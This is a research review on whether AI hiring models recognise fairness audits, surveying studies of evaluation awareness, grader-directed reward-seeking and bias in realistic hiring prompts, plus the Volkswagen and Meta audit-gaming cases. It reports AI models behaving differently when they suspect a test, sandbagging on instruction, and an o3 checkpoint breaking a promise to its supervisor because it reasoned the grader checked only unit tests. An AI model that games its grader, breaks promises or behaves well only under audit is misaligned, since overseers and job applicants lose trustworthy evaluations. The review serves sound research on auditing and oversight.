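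Models that write out their reasoning before answering sometimes write that a prompt looks like a test. To measure how often this happens, Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 outputs from each of their six models on the honesty benchmark. Another language model scored each output from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to being tested).

At least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. No model had more than six outputs in 3,000 that scored 2 (explicit awareness) or 3 (strategic adaptation). The remarks were also only weakly related to the internal signal. Across all models and layers, the correlation between the probe's reading of a prompt and the score of the output stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models it was no higher than a random direction would give. Although the signal rarely makes a model talk about being tested in normal operation, it can do so.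 When the researchers artificially pushed the activations towards the "test" side, the average score rose by between 0.2 and 1.5 points in all four models they tried.

An auditor who searches a hiring model's written reasoning for phrases like "this seems to be a test" and finds none therefore has only weak evidence that the model hasn't noticed the test. If a tool outputs only a number, the auditor has no reasoning to search.

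Frontier models have commented on being tested much more often in safety tests. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs designed to tempt it into scheming. They also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report published alongside the model), where the rate of such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. These tests put a model in dramatic situations, unlike tests that use ordinary résumés.

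Later system cards describe evidence that models consider graders without mentioning them in their written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises two of these cards. For Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's monitor of internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased over training, and suppressing the internal representation of the grader lowered the model's training scores. Heidari and colleagues list OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro among the company documents that report evaluation awareness.

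According to an Anthropic system card that Heidari and colleagues cite, an outside group declined to assess whether a frontier model was aligned, because the model's output referred to being tested so often that the group considered its results unreliable.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Most experiments on behaviour use harmful requests, because refusals are easy to count. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models requests from a standard set of 200, sometimes adding a sentence that described the situation, and had another language model judge the responses.

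| What the prompt added | Average share of harmful requests the models complied with |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0% |
| The situation is real | 12.2% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% |

Both sentences made the models more careful by similar amounts, with average compliance differing by only one percentage point between them. Compliance changed more in some individual models. Of 140 comparisons with the plain requests, 21 were statistically significant, and one mid-sized model, Qwen2-7B, complied 30 percentage points more often when the prompt called the situation hypothetical. On harmless prompts that were identical in both conditions, the measured difference averaged 0.14 points, so random noise doesn't explain the larger shifts.

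The researchers also compared 2,587 matched pairs of real and hypothetical prompts on a small DeepSeek model. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7% under the hypothetical wording, but compliance hardly changed, at 11.2% and 11.4%. Ambiguous answers replaced most of the missing refusals. A hypothetical request is also not quite the same as a test, since people often ask chatbots hypothetical questions.

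Changing a model's internal signal for being tested is a better way to study how it behaves when it works out for itself that it is being graded. Telling the model that it is being graded doesn't reveal this. Nayan and colleagues shifted the activations of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model along the test-versus-real direction at three layers. The share of harmful requests that succeeded changed by 7.5 percentage points, while random shifts of the same kind had no such effect. This is decent evidence that the signal can influence behaviour. The model became less safe when shifted towards "test" and safer when shifted towards "real use". Nayan and colleagues conclude that benchmarks generally make models look safer than they are, but their own experiment suggests the opposite for this model.

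Nguyen and colleagues instructed Llama-3.3-70B to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which cut its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%, and then tried to undo the effect. Steering with their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Telling the model in the prompt that it was in deployment recovered 83%. Steering with other internal features recovered up to 25%, but a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, so recoveries of that size are weak evidence about awareness of tests.

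Other published findings also conflict. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which manipulating the internal signal changed how often models complied with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two studies that found much smaller effects. Sheshadri and colleagues found a compliance gap above 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues found that models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

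Skill at recognising tests doesn't seem to predict the size of the change in behaviour either. Nayan and colleagues compared six measures of awareness across their models, and only one of the 15 pairs was significantly correlated. Models that were better at sorting transcripts tended to be less affected by how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79, which barely changed after adjusting for model size). A high AUROC is therefore not a sign that a model's audit results are unreliable.

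### Why training might favour the grader

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader rewards exactly what the developers want, a model that optimises for completing the task and one that optimises for the score give the same answers, so training does not favour the first. If the grader has flaws, the model that optimises for the score scores higher.

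A small calculation illustrates how this could spread. Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of attempts, that those attempts score 0.8 on average and the rest 0.6, and that each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their score. If p is the share of attempts with the trait, it changes in one round by:

p × (1 − p) × (0.8 − 0.6) / average score

The average score is 0.62, so the share rises from 10% to 12.9%. After ten rounds it reaches about 66%, although nobody directly rewarded reasoning about the grader.

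This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a toy system where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A separate trait became more common when it correlated positively with quality and less common when it correlated negatively. The trait could not spread if no action showed it at the start.

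*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for a similar question. Its "trait selection decomposition" quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can identify and change those behind an unwanted trait. The framework doesn't by itself establish that today's models aim to please graders. That depends on how often they reason that way and how much reward it earns.

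Reward-seeking may become more useful as training becomes more varied. Working out what the grader checks can help on nearly all tasks, while a trick that works on one kind of coding problem is useless on others. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant even when it starts out very rare, provided training is varied enough.

Højmark and colleagues looked for this in a real training run. They used checkpoints from a version of OpenAI's o3 that had undergone reinforcement learning to improve its abilities but no safety training. Telling the model what its grader rewarded might have revealed that this was an experiment, so they changed its beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. One copy of the model learned from these that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second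 copy learned the reverse.

Each copy then faced a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

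The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one late transcript, the model recalled that leadership regards any broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run only the unit tests, and broke the promise. Results were similar on a second task, about falsifying reports.

The researchers also tried the method on harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, while its preferences among users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the others.

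As a check, the researchers trained three versions of an open model: one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please company leadership. The method identified the right target in most cases. On three of the four task sets, however, it suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader, possibly because the original model already tended to do so.

vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the finding by applying the method to Olmo 3 before and after its reinforcement learning, but found no such effect. The two runs may differ in length, in the tasks or in how well the models learned from the invented documents. For now, the o3 result is good evidence that reinforcement learning *can* make a model more sensitive to its grader, but not that it usually does. The o3 checkpoints tested also lacked the safety training that the released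 model had.

A model that aims to satisfy its grader doesn't necessarily behave badly. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a model that considers rigging its code to pass the tests, concludes that a grader would probably catch it, and solves the problem properly. A hiring model might likewise rate men and women evenly because it concludes that an auditor would probably catch any bias. It would pass a fair audit honestly, and any discrimination would start only with applicants whose ratings it believed no one would check.

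Such a model might also recognise experiments like these as tests. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which GPT-5.5 treats a conflict between grader and user as a test and writes its code the way the user prefers, so its answer looks the same as one from a model that cares about users.

### What carries over to discrimination tests

Discrimination tests are a very small part of this research. Of Li and colleagues' 413 test transcripts, 11 come from Discrim-Eval, a set of questions about discrimination in language models' decisions, and 10 from KoBBQ, a Korean benchmark on social bias. Both sets were already in Needham's collection. They count towards the overall AUROC, which doesn't measure how recognisable either set was on its own. The experiments on behaviour measured refusals, exam scores, coding style and broken promises, but none measured whether recognising a test changed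 how a model rated one group compared with another.

A strong model could probably recognise many discrimination tests, especially short questions in a fixed template. Matched applications based on real files are probably harder to recognise, though a placeholder where a spouse's name should be might reveal that they are tests. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* also cites research finding that models are more sensitive to safety tests than to tests of ability. A question that names an applicant's race and asks for a yes or no seems closer to a safety test.

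The size and direction of any effect on an impact ratio are much harder to guess. A model that becomes more cautious or more generous under test does so for everyone unless something ties the change to group membership. If the screening tool raised all its selection rates by a fifth when it detected a test, men would go from 50% to 60% and women from 35% to 42%. The impact ratio would stay at 0.70, and the parity gap would widen from 0.15 to 0.18. To look fairer, the model would have to favour women specifically or apply a standard that happens to help them. Training against bias could plausibly teach it to do so when an applicant's sex is conspicuous, but these studies didn't test that.

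Researchers could settle the matter fairly directly by taking one set of realistic applications, adding or removing the cues that mark them as artificial without changing anything relevant to the job, and comparing selection rates by group. This would also separate the effect of recognising a test from the other reasons measured bias changes between simple and realistic prompts. Detecting a rise in women's selection rate from 35% to 40% would take about 1,500 women in each condition if the two conditions used different applications, and usually fewer if they used the same ones.

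## Experiments comparing bias tests with realistic hiring tasks

Other experiments measure hiring decisions and compare short bias tests with prompts closer to those an employer might write. Some models treat Black and White candidates almost equally in the short test but quite differently when the prompt describes a real company. Few of these experiments checked whether the models identified the short prompt as a test, so the cause of the difference is still unclear.

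### The same résumés, with and without an employer

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) used up to 120 real résumés from information technology workers and gave each one four identities (Black or White, male or female) by changing the name and pronouns. A language model acting as a screening agent then decided whether to interview the candidate. In the simple version, it read little more than the résumé and answered yes or no. In the main realistic version, the prompt also named Meta as the employer, listed job locations in California and Seattle, and included a long description of the company's culture from its careers site.

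Every prompt in both versions contained one of four instructions against bias:

- A short reminder that discriminating by gender, race or pregnancy is illegal.
- A strongly worded warning, taken from earlier work by Tamkin and colleagues, that demographic characteristics must not influence the decision, even in favour of historically disadvantaged groups.
- An instruction to look for hidden assumptions, and for unnecessary requirements that might exclude a protected group.
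- Three paragraphs on fair hiring, including a warning that favouring candidates by race in either direction risks replacing one bias with another.

The table averages the published results over the four instructions.

| Model | Simple prompt: White / Black candidates accepted | Meta prompt: White / Black candidates accepted | Impact ratio with the Meta prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 86% / 88% | 34% / 46% | 0.75 |
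| Gemma-3 12B | 86% / 85% | 48% / 59% | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% / 81% | 45% / 53% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% / 85% | 63% / 72% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 75% / 76% | 56% / 63% | 0.90 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% / 93% | 81% / 85% | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% / 95% | 79% / 81% | 0.97 |

No model had a racial gap above 2 percentage points in the simple version. With Meta's text, all seven models favoured Black candidates, by up to 12 points. The four-fifths rule applies to whichever group is accepted less often, so Mistral would pass an audit on the simple prompt, where its ratio was 0.98, but fail on the realistic one, where White candidates were at a disadvantage. Some individual instructions gave worse results than the averages. With the short legal reminder, for example, Mistral accepted 44% of Black candidates and 30% of White candidates, a ratio of 0.67.

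The gender gaps favoured women and were usually smaller. They were also weaker evidence that models look fair only in tests, because GPT-4o already favoured women by nearly 4 points in the simple version. Meta's text raised the gap to about 6.

None of the four instructions worked reliably. The instruction about hidden assumptions left a racial gap of 0.4 points in Gemma-2 and 15 points in Mistral. Changing the employer also had unpredictable effects. When the prompt described General Motors and instructed the model to accept only about the top 10% of candidates, Mistral's average gap was 6 points, half what it was with Meta. Gemma-2's gap rose from 2 points with Meta to 5 with General Motors.

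Karvonen and Marks also asked the models for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer. With Meta's text, Gemini's racial gap nearly disappeared, but GPT-4o's still averaged nearly 4 points. Adding the instruction to accept only the top 10% brought Gemini's gap back to about 7 points.

Removing names did not eliminate the bias. The researchers added a line to each anonymised résumé saying that the candidate belonged to a college's alumni technology network. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. With Meta's text, the four open models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges by 2 to 8 points on average. A college's name carries information about prestige as well as race, so this test isolates the effect of race less well than the one with names.

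### Reasons that leave out race and gender

Karvonen and Marks searched the models' written reasoning for signs of this preference, using keywords and GPT-4o, but found no case in which a model cited race or gender. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when only the candidate's identity changed. In one case, it accepted "Tamika Williams", citing her transferable government experience, but rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same résumé, partly because his experience was mostly in government.

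In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues automated the search for such unmentioned influences. One language model reads 30 applications and suggests attributes that might affect the decision. The system then writes two versions of each application, one with the attribute and one without, and the audited model decides on both. If the attribute changes significantly more decisions in one direction than in the other, a judge model reads the reasoning behind the changed decisions. The researchers count a bias as unmentioned if no more than 30% of those explanations cite the attribute as a reason. Even a statement that the attribute was "not a factor" counts as citing it.

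They tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions, using résumés from Karvonen and Marks for the hiring task. Most of the hiring biases that the models didn't mention favoured women or Black candidates, by about 3 to 5 percentage points. The system also found, without being told to look for it, that QwQ-32B accepted candidates 4 points more often when their résumés showed ability in Spanish. On loans, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and cited religion in only 12% of the decisions that changed.

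The distinction between mentioned and unmentioned is imprecise, though. For Claude Sonnet 4, one version of the gender test counted as unmentioned and a nearly identical one did not. A third of the reported biases also have confidence intervals that include zero. The method is better for finding attributes worth testing than for determining how large any one bias is.

A model that leaves race out of its explanation isn't necessarily concealing anything. It may produce the explanation after a racial preference has already affected the decision, whether in a test or in ordinary use.

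### Editing out the preference

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the preference from inside the four open models. Using a separate set of artificial cases, they calculated the models' average internal activations for each group. The difference between the two averages, after scaling, gives a direction u that represents race or gender. If b is the midpoint between the groups along that direction, the edit replaces each activation v with:

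v − (v·u − b) × u

This moves every candidate to the same neutral point along u and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. The researchers applied the edit at every layer and every word fragment. The average gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting they tried, and usually below 1 point. The edit also reduced the college gaps, even though the directions came from other data, which suggests that those gaps were at least partly due to race.

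The results for single instructions were less consistent, with one gender gap still at about 5 points. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points and raised Gemma-3 12B's overall acceptance rate with Meta's text from 54% to 67%. Raising the acceptance rate of White candidates to that of Black candidates would have added only about 5 points to the overall rate.

The edit's success is good evidence that the gaps depend on how the models represent race and gender internally. It doesn't explain why that representation affected decisions so much more when the prompt described Meta.

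### Training has changed the direction of bias

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) audited 14 models with a design copied from field experiments on human recruiters. They matched fictional candidates to about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs, making 24,024 pairs in which only the name differed, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The prompt gave the company, job title and location, and asked for a one-word decision on whether to call the candidate.

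GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose White names 2.12 points more often than Black names. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models with gender results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

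These results suggest that newer models have removed or reversed an older bias, but the evidence for that older bias comes from a single model, GPT-3.5. Gaebler and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 gave *higher* ratings to women and minority candidates in their study of Texas teaching applications. That preference persisted when they reworded the prompt, told the model to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines, or replaced the diverse Texas district with a mostly White one in West Virginia. The two studies used different tasks and may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but whatever explains their conflicting results, it is too broad to conclude that GPT-3.5 favours White candidates.

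*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) provides more direct evidence about training. It compares ten models before and after alignment, the later stage of training that makes a model follow instructions and human preferences. The candidate profiles covered 177 occupations and explicitly stated each person's race, gender and disability status. Across all the aligned models, women were 13% more likely to get a positive decision than otherwise identical men, and Black candidates were 8% more likely than White candidates. Disabled candidates were 6% less likely than those without disabilities. In the ten models compared before and after, alignment made the advantages for women and Black candidates about five times as large.

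That multiple is less dramatic than it sounds, because much of the increase came from models giving more weight to everything in the profile. Before alignment, the models barely responded to race, gender or qualifications, and alignment multiplied the weight on qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to qualifications, the weight on race and gender grew by roughly 10% to 50%.

### What the format of a test can produce by itself

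A measured bias may come from how the auditor asks the question. For example, in *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, changing only the additional information about activities and interests. Each version either suggested an Anglo, Chinese, Indian, Vietnamese or First Nations background, with clues that ranged from explicit to subtle, or contained no clue. All versions listed English as the only language.

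Nine open models correctly inferred the background from this text alone 76% of the time overall. They were always right when the clues were explicit, and right 9% to 69% of the time, depending on the model, when the clues were subtle. Deleting names and languages from a résumé therefore doesn't hide a candidate's background from a model, at least when the hobbies and community work remain.

The models could infer candidates' backgrounds, but this did not lead to a clear hiring bias. When the models had to pick one of two résumés, candidates from other backgrounds seemed to do far worse than Anglo candidates, with a selection ratio of 0.39. But when ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of cases. When the models scored résumés separately from 0 to 100, any shared difference between minority and Anglo candidates was under 0.13 points. Chen and Xiao call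 the 0.39 ratio spurious and attribute it to the forced choice, which made the models lean heavily towards the first résumé and towards résumés with more content.

Whether an auditor should ignore such a result depends on how the employer uses the model. If the employer asks for separate scores, the forced choice measures a decision the model never makes for that employer. If the employer has one interview slot and asks the model to choose between two equal candidates, a consistent preference in breaking ties would affect who gets the interview. The audit should therefore use the same kind of question as the employer.

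The wording of a test sometimes matters more than its structure. In *Position*, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) asked an unchanged Qwen2.5-7B model to write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. The rate of stereotyped keywords for the worst-affected group was 6.5% in descriptions of job applicants, 23% in stories, 13% in notes on workplace incidents and 4% in personnel memos. An auditor who flags any rate above 5% would flag the model for its stories and clear it for its memos. But the model made no hiring decisions, and the four groups looked almost the same when the researchers combined all the prompts. The experiment illustrates how unstable a verdict can be, but it doesn't show an impact ratio changing.

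Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, tested multiple-choice fairness benchmarks on 13 models. They varied how the answer options appeared and whether the model gave its answer or its reasons first, and ran each of the 22 combinations five times. For the typical model and topic, these choices explained between 55% and 90% of the variation in the score, depending on the measure. The rest came from chance differences between repeated runs, so the figures show that format matters more than random noise, but not how its effect compares with that of race or gender.

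As an alternative, the researchers moved the fairness questions into conversations between two copies of the same model. They told one copy that it was, for example, a Black physician, and gave the other no identity. They then measured how often each copy switched to the other's answer. Across 8 million conversations with eight open models, some patterns held on all three benchmarks. Copies with an assigned identity tended to keep their own answers more often, especially when the identity was Black or older. One model, GLM 4.7 Flash, was more likely to adopt the other copy's view after learning that it was Black.

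Only a minority of the combinations of model and identity gave consistent results on all three benchmarks. A debate between two chatbots is also not much like screening job applicants, and the researchers didn't check whether the models recognised the debate as an experiment. The study is useful evidence that some differences persist across benchmarks, but an auditor can't infer from it what a hiring tool would do.

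### Why the gap might grow in a realistic prompt

Part of the change that Karvonen and Marks measured is probably an arithmetic effect of lower acceptance rates. In the simple version, most models accepted more than 80% of candidates, which left few rejections to distribute unequally. With Meta's text they became much stricter, so a preference of the same strength could affect more decisions.

The table allows a rough estimate of how much of the change stricter selection explains. With Meta's text, Mistral's odds of accepting a Black candidate (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 1.63 times its odds of accepting a White one. In the simple version, Mistral accepted 86% of White candidates. Applying the same multiple there gives 91% for Black candidates, a gap of 5 points, while the measured gap was 2. By this estimate, stricter selection explains about 70% of the change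 for Mistral but only about a third for GPT-4o, so something else in the prompt also made a difference.

Stricter selection may also help explain the odd result with written reasoning. When Gemini reasoned first, it accepted between 81% and 93% of each racial group under the various instructions and showed almost no racial gap. When it was also told to accept only the top 10%, it accepted between 37% and 57%, and the gap returned.

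Another possibility is that the added text changes the task. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that inclusive language in job advertisements gave non-White candidates an advantage, while coded language about "cultural fit" put them at a disadvantage. Meta's careers page contains much inclusive language, and a model might reasonably treat it as a hint about whom the company wants.

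Karvonen and Marks tested this explanation by deleting the part of Meta's text about accessibility and engagement, and the gaps stayed about the same size. This weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out. The remaining text still listed "Give people a voice" and "Serve everyone" among Meta's principles. The General Motors text had a paragraph headed "Be Inclusive", and Palantir's began with the company's need for a wide range of backgrounds. A stronger test would use a company description with no such language.

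Developers' anti-bias training may also cover short, familiar prompts better than long, unusual ones. Wang and colleagues report evidence that alignment increases the preference for women and Black candidates, which fits part of this account. A model might learn a general tendency to favour these groups, along with a narrower habit of treating everyone alike when a prompt closely resembles a bias test from its training. The company description would then make the prompt too different from those tests for the habit to apply. Nobody has tested this directly. Researchers could start with Olmo 3, whose training data is public, and check whether the gap grows as prompts become less like the training examples.

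The remaining explanation is that the models recognise the simple prompt as a test and behave more fairly because of it. Two studies provide some evidence for this. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) studied how measured gender bias changes when a prompt makes the task more or less obvious, and later researchers cite it as showing that models behave more carefully when prompts resemble benchmarks. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which asks models to allocate charitable aid, found larger disparities when the prompt disguised the comparison between groups. But disguised prompts also differ in content from obvious ones, so neither result isolates the effect of a model recognising that it is being tested.

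The best evidence on hiring comes from *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), which tested five models released in 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. In the obvious version of the test, a model ranked four copies of the same application under names from four racial groups. In the disguised version, the four applications also differed in quality, and the researchers rotated the names so that each group got equally strong applications over the whole experiment. They later showed each model the request it had been given and asked what the request was for.

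When asked to describe the requests in their own words, the models called 89% of the obvious bias tests tests of fairness or bias, compared with 2% of the disguised ones. When a multiple-choice question included "a test of fairness" as an option, they chose it for 70% of the disguised requests, but also for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison. Much of the apparent recognition in the multiple-choice answers therefore came from offering that option.

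The disguised version should have exposed any preference the models were hiding because they recognised the test, but it showed almost none. Across 750 disguised hiring comparisons, Black and White candidates' average ranks differed by 0.008 places out of four, and the data rule out a penalty for Black candidates larger than about 0.05 places. The models also made yes-or-no hiring decisions on single applications, which they never described in their own words as fairness tests. The racial gap in those decisions was 0.2 points and not significant.

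The obvious version is harder to interpret. The models ranked all four candidates equal every time, but they also did so when the copies differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. Equal ranks are also the right answer for identical applications. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore write that the link between recognition and tied ranks "cannot be tested here".

A mistake in the researchers' own experiment shows how easily an audit can produce a false finding of bias. Two reworded versions of the hiring prompt seemed to lower the ratings of Black candidates, in one case by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, because a scheduling error had paired Black names with weaker applications. When the researchers compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places. This was more than any measured effect of race or gender on the rankings,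 but the data were too noisy to establish which was really larger.

This study counts against the idea that current models generally hide racial bias in tests they recognise. It doesn't explain the results with Meta's text, because its prompts were minimal and named no employer. It also used only 12 basic applications per field and signalled race and gender only through names. Stricter selection and the influence of unfamiliar context seem more likely to explain the Meta results than models recognising the test. Those explanations require fewer assumptions, and the models Wang and colleagues tested showed clear preferences even when profiles stated race and gender outright, which made it very obvious that they were being tested for bias.

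### A trade article's claim that models fake their audits

*The AI That Knows When It's Being Watched* (2025), an article in the recruiting trade publication ERE, gives a more alarming account of this research. It describes "a new study" in which AI systems behaved well during audits but drifted back to biased patterns in everyday use. According to the article, changing the company name was enough to make the model stop behaving fairly, and training for compliance had taught it to appear fair without being fair.

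The article doesn't name the study. Its detail about company names closely matches a paper by Karvonen and Marks from earlier the same year. But the article also describes a comparison of models before and after training, which Karvonen and Marks did not make. The writer may have combined their results with research on a different subject.

If Karvonen and Marks's paper is the source, it doesn't support the article's reading. They didn't measure or vary whether a model thought it was being tested. They raise the subject only in one sentence of an appendix, where they note that it is hard to tell real fairness from a performance when models know they are being evaluated. The gaps also favoured Black and female candidates, so the models did not return to "old habits" in the usual sense. Even the realistic prompts kept the instructions against discrimination, which are a fairly strong hint that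 someone is checking for bias.

The article advises employers to test with realistic data, vary the prompts and keep monitoring after deployment. This advice is better than the article's explanation, since it makes sense whether a model has detected the audit or just responded to a paragraph about company culture.

### The experiment nobody has run

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published the direct test suggested earlier, which would change only a hiring model's belief that it is being audited and then compare the impact ratios. Vohra and Ravikiran come closest, but they used different sets of applications in their obvious and disguised versions.

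It is hard to change a model's belief about whether it is being tested without also changing the task, since the model may treat a sentence like "this is a bias audit" as an instruction to be careful. Researchers could instead train copies of one model on invented documents, as Højmark and colleagues did for beliefs about graders. Some documents would describe a certain application portal as a testing site, and others as a live system. With an open model, researchers could also adjust the internal signal for being tested, as in the experiments on refusals.

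Each belief should then be paired with both a bare prompt and a full company description. If recognition causes the difference, the gap should shrink whenever the model believes it is in a test, even with the company description present. If the company description causes it, the gap should be larger with the description than without it, whatever the model believes. Both could contribute, and the four combinations would show how much each does.

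The existing studies suggest several precautions:

- The model should fill a fixed number of interview places, so that a change in overall strictness can't pass for a change in bias.
- Researchers should check the model's belief with an open question, since a multiple-choice list can suggest the answer.
- A control version should vary something irrelevant, such as a hobby, to show whether the belief affects race and gender in particular.
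- Researchers should plant a disparity of known size in some of the results and confirm that their analysis finds it.

About 630 résumés would be enough to detect a 5-point change in the racial gap, roughly five times as many as Karvonen and Marks used. This assumes that the model gives different decisions to the Black and White versions of one résumé in ten, and that these differences under one belief are unrelated to those under the other. A company that sells a hiring tool could run the experiment on its own system, with its real prompts and past applications, more easily than any outside researcher could.

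## What companies have done when they could see the test

Nobody has yet isolated what a hiring model does when it infers that it is being audited. What companies do when they can see the test is better documented, and the clearest cases come from outside discrimination law.

### Volkswagen's test detector

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling about 482,000 diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test. In that test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed, published sequence of speeds. According to the agency's notice of violation, the software checked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. If these matched the test, the engine used a setting that Volkswagen called the "dyno calibration", which kept emissions of nitrogen oxides within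 the legal limit. On the road it used a different setting, and emissions were 10 to 40 times the limit.

The research group that exposed this, the International Council on Clean Transportation, expected American diesels to do well when it commissioned West Virginia University to measure their emissions in ordinary driving. The university's team put portable instruments in three cars. In the 2014 results, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly met it. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator then tested updated cars and found little improvement. Volkswagen admitted what it had done only after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesels.

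The case shows that a large company will deliberately build test recognition into a product when the test is predictable and passing honestly is expensive. It also shows that outsiders can uncover such a scheme by measuring the product in real use, although the road results alone didn't prove intent.

Hiring tools are much harder to check this way. Anyone can buy a car and drive it, and one vehicle is enough to reveal emissions of 15 times the limit. Detecting a disparity in hiring requires an employer's decisions on many applicants, which outsiders usually can't see.

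### Meta and the Japanese scam advertisements

Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported a more recent case on 31 December 2025, using internal Meta documents (story reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*). Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta feared they would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Meta knew the regulators were judging its progress by searching its Ad Library, a public database of the advertisements on its platforms.

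Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scams in the library. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. According to the documents, the aim was to make such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". After a few months, the searches turned up fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days of that week. Japan did not require verification.

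Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that this was not misleading, because the company removed the advertisements from its platforms as well as from the library. He said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer scams on the platforms, and that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year.

The first part of that reply distinguishes this case from fairwashing in the sense used here, because Meta didn't show regulators one set of advertisements and users another. The second part holds only if the searched advertisements are typical of the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 scam advertisements and 500 of them match the popular searches. Deleting those 500 removes every scam that the regulators can find, but only 5% of those that users see. Meta was also running a wider enforcement campaign in Japan, so the true improvement was probably larger than in this example, but regulators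 couldn't tell from the searches how large it was. User reports would be a better check, but Stone's figure for them was global and came from Meta.

Godinot and colleagues cite the case as an example of audit manipulation and say Meta monitored the keywords that Japanese regulators used. Reuters gives a slightly different account, in which Meta took the most popular searches by all users of the library in Japan, assuming that regulators were making similar ones, so it didn't need to identify the auditor. A hiring vendor could do something similar if auditors drew their applicants' names from a well-known published list.

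Meta later extended the tactic to other countries. The story, which Carrier Management (2025) also carried, quotes a document about "a vast keyword list by country" that was "meant to mimic what regulators may search for". Meta also changed the library so that its systems rechecked every advertisement that appeared in a new search. This makes fresh test cases, the usual remedy, less effective, because even an unforeseen search would trigger extra enforcement on its results.

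Meta had a clear financial motive, according to the documents. It estimated that verifying all advertisers would cost about $2 billion and could reduce its revenue by up to 4.8%. The documents Reuters reviewed aren't public, and Meta disputes that it tried to stall regulation. But Stone's quoted reply defends the deletions rather than denying them. The case is good evidence that a company will concentrate its improvements where it expects an inspector to look.

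### TikTok's research data

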